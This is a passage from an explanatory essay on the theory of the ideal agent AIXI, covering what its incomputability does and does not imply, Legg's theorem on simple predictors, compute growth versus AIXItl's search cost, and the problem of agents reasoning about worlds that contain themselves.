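Theorems about AIXI can therefore still be relevant even though no one can compute it. The upper bound and the guarantees for mixtures hold for agents that run on real computers. Theorems that depend on AIXI's class containing *every* computable environment don't apply to these agents.

*From AGI to ASI* compares the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't by itself explain how to build a modern engine. But the ceiling AIXI sets is harder to use than the one in thermodynamics. Anyone can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures, whereas a program can only approach AIXI's score from below, with no bound on the error. The report also concedes that it is hard to determine from the known limits on superintelligence, including those from logic and computability, whether it could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing.

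It also doesn't follow from AIXI's incomputability that general intelligence is impossible. Roger Penrose and John Lucas made a similar inference from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, concluding that mathematical understanding can't be a computation. Wyeth's *Paradigms for computation* faults such arguments for picturing a computer as a fixed set of instructions that must always give the right answer. Learning systems take in huge amounts of data from the world, and they are useful although they sometimes fail. They also do mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI-constructed proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem. The theorems about AIXI rule out a program that is optimal, or nearly optimal for small enough ε, after *every* history. A program can fall short of that and still outperform people at everything they do.

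It would be the same mistake to conclude from Legg's theorem that every simple learning algorithm performs poorly. The theorem implies that no simple predictor can learn all fairly complex sequences, but Wyeth points out that a simple algorithm can become a complicated predictor by first training on a large amount of data. An opponent who hasn't seen the training data can't construct the sequence that would defeat it. In the extreme case, the algorithm treats the first part of its input as another learning program and runs it.

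Faster hardware will not close the gap either. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply it by 10¹⁰, or about 2³³. Since each extra bit of program length doubles AIXItl's work, it could then search programs only about 33 bits longer, or about four characters of text.

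### Incomputable, or outside the world?

Critics of AIXI as an ideal also object that it stands outside the world it models, so it can't reason correctly about itself or about other agents of the same kind. *From AGI to ASI* lists this separately from incomputability, although AIXI's hypotheses exclude AIXI itself because it is incomputable.

Whether an agent can be computed is a separate question from whether it can reason about worlds that contain it. MC-AIXI-CTW is an ordinary computer program, but none of its context trees describes a world with MC-AIXI-CTW in it. Agents that use a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like themselves, but no program can compute these agents exactly. An agent can therefore meet Leike and Hutter's criterion and still be a poor model of a machine that has to reason about its own place in the world.

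AIXI also treats its actions as inputs to the world from outside. It has no hypothesis in which damage to its own hardware changes how it will choose later. A computable version that keeps this division between agent and environment has the same limitation, however fast it runs, while embedded agents avoid it.
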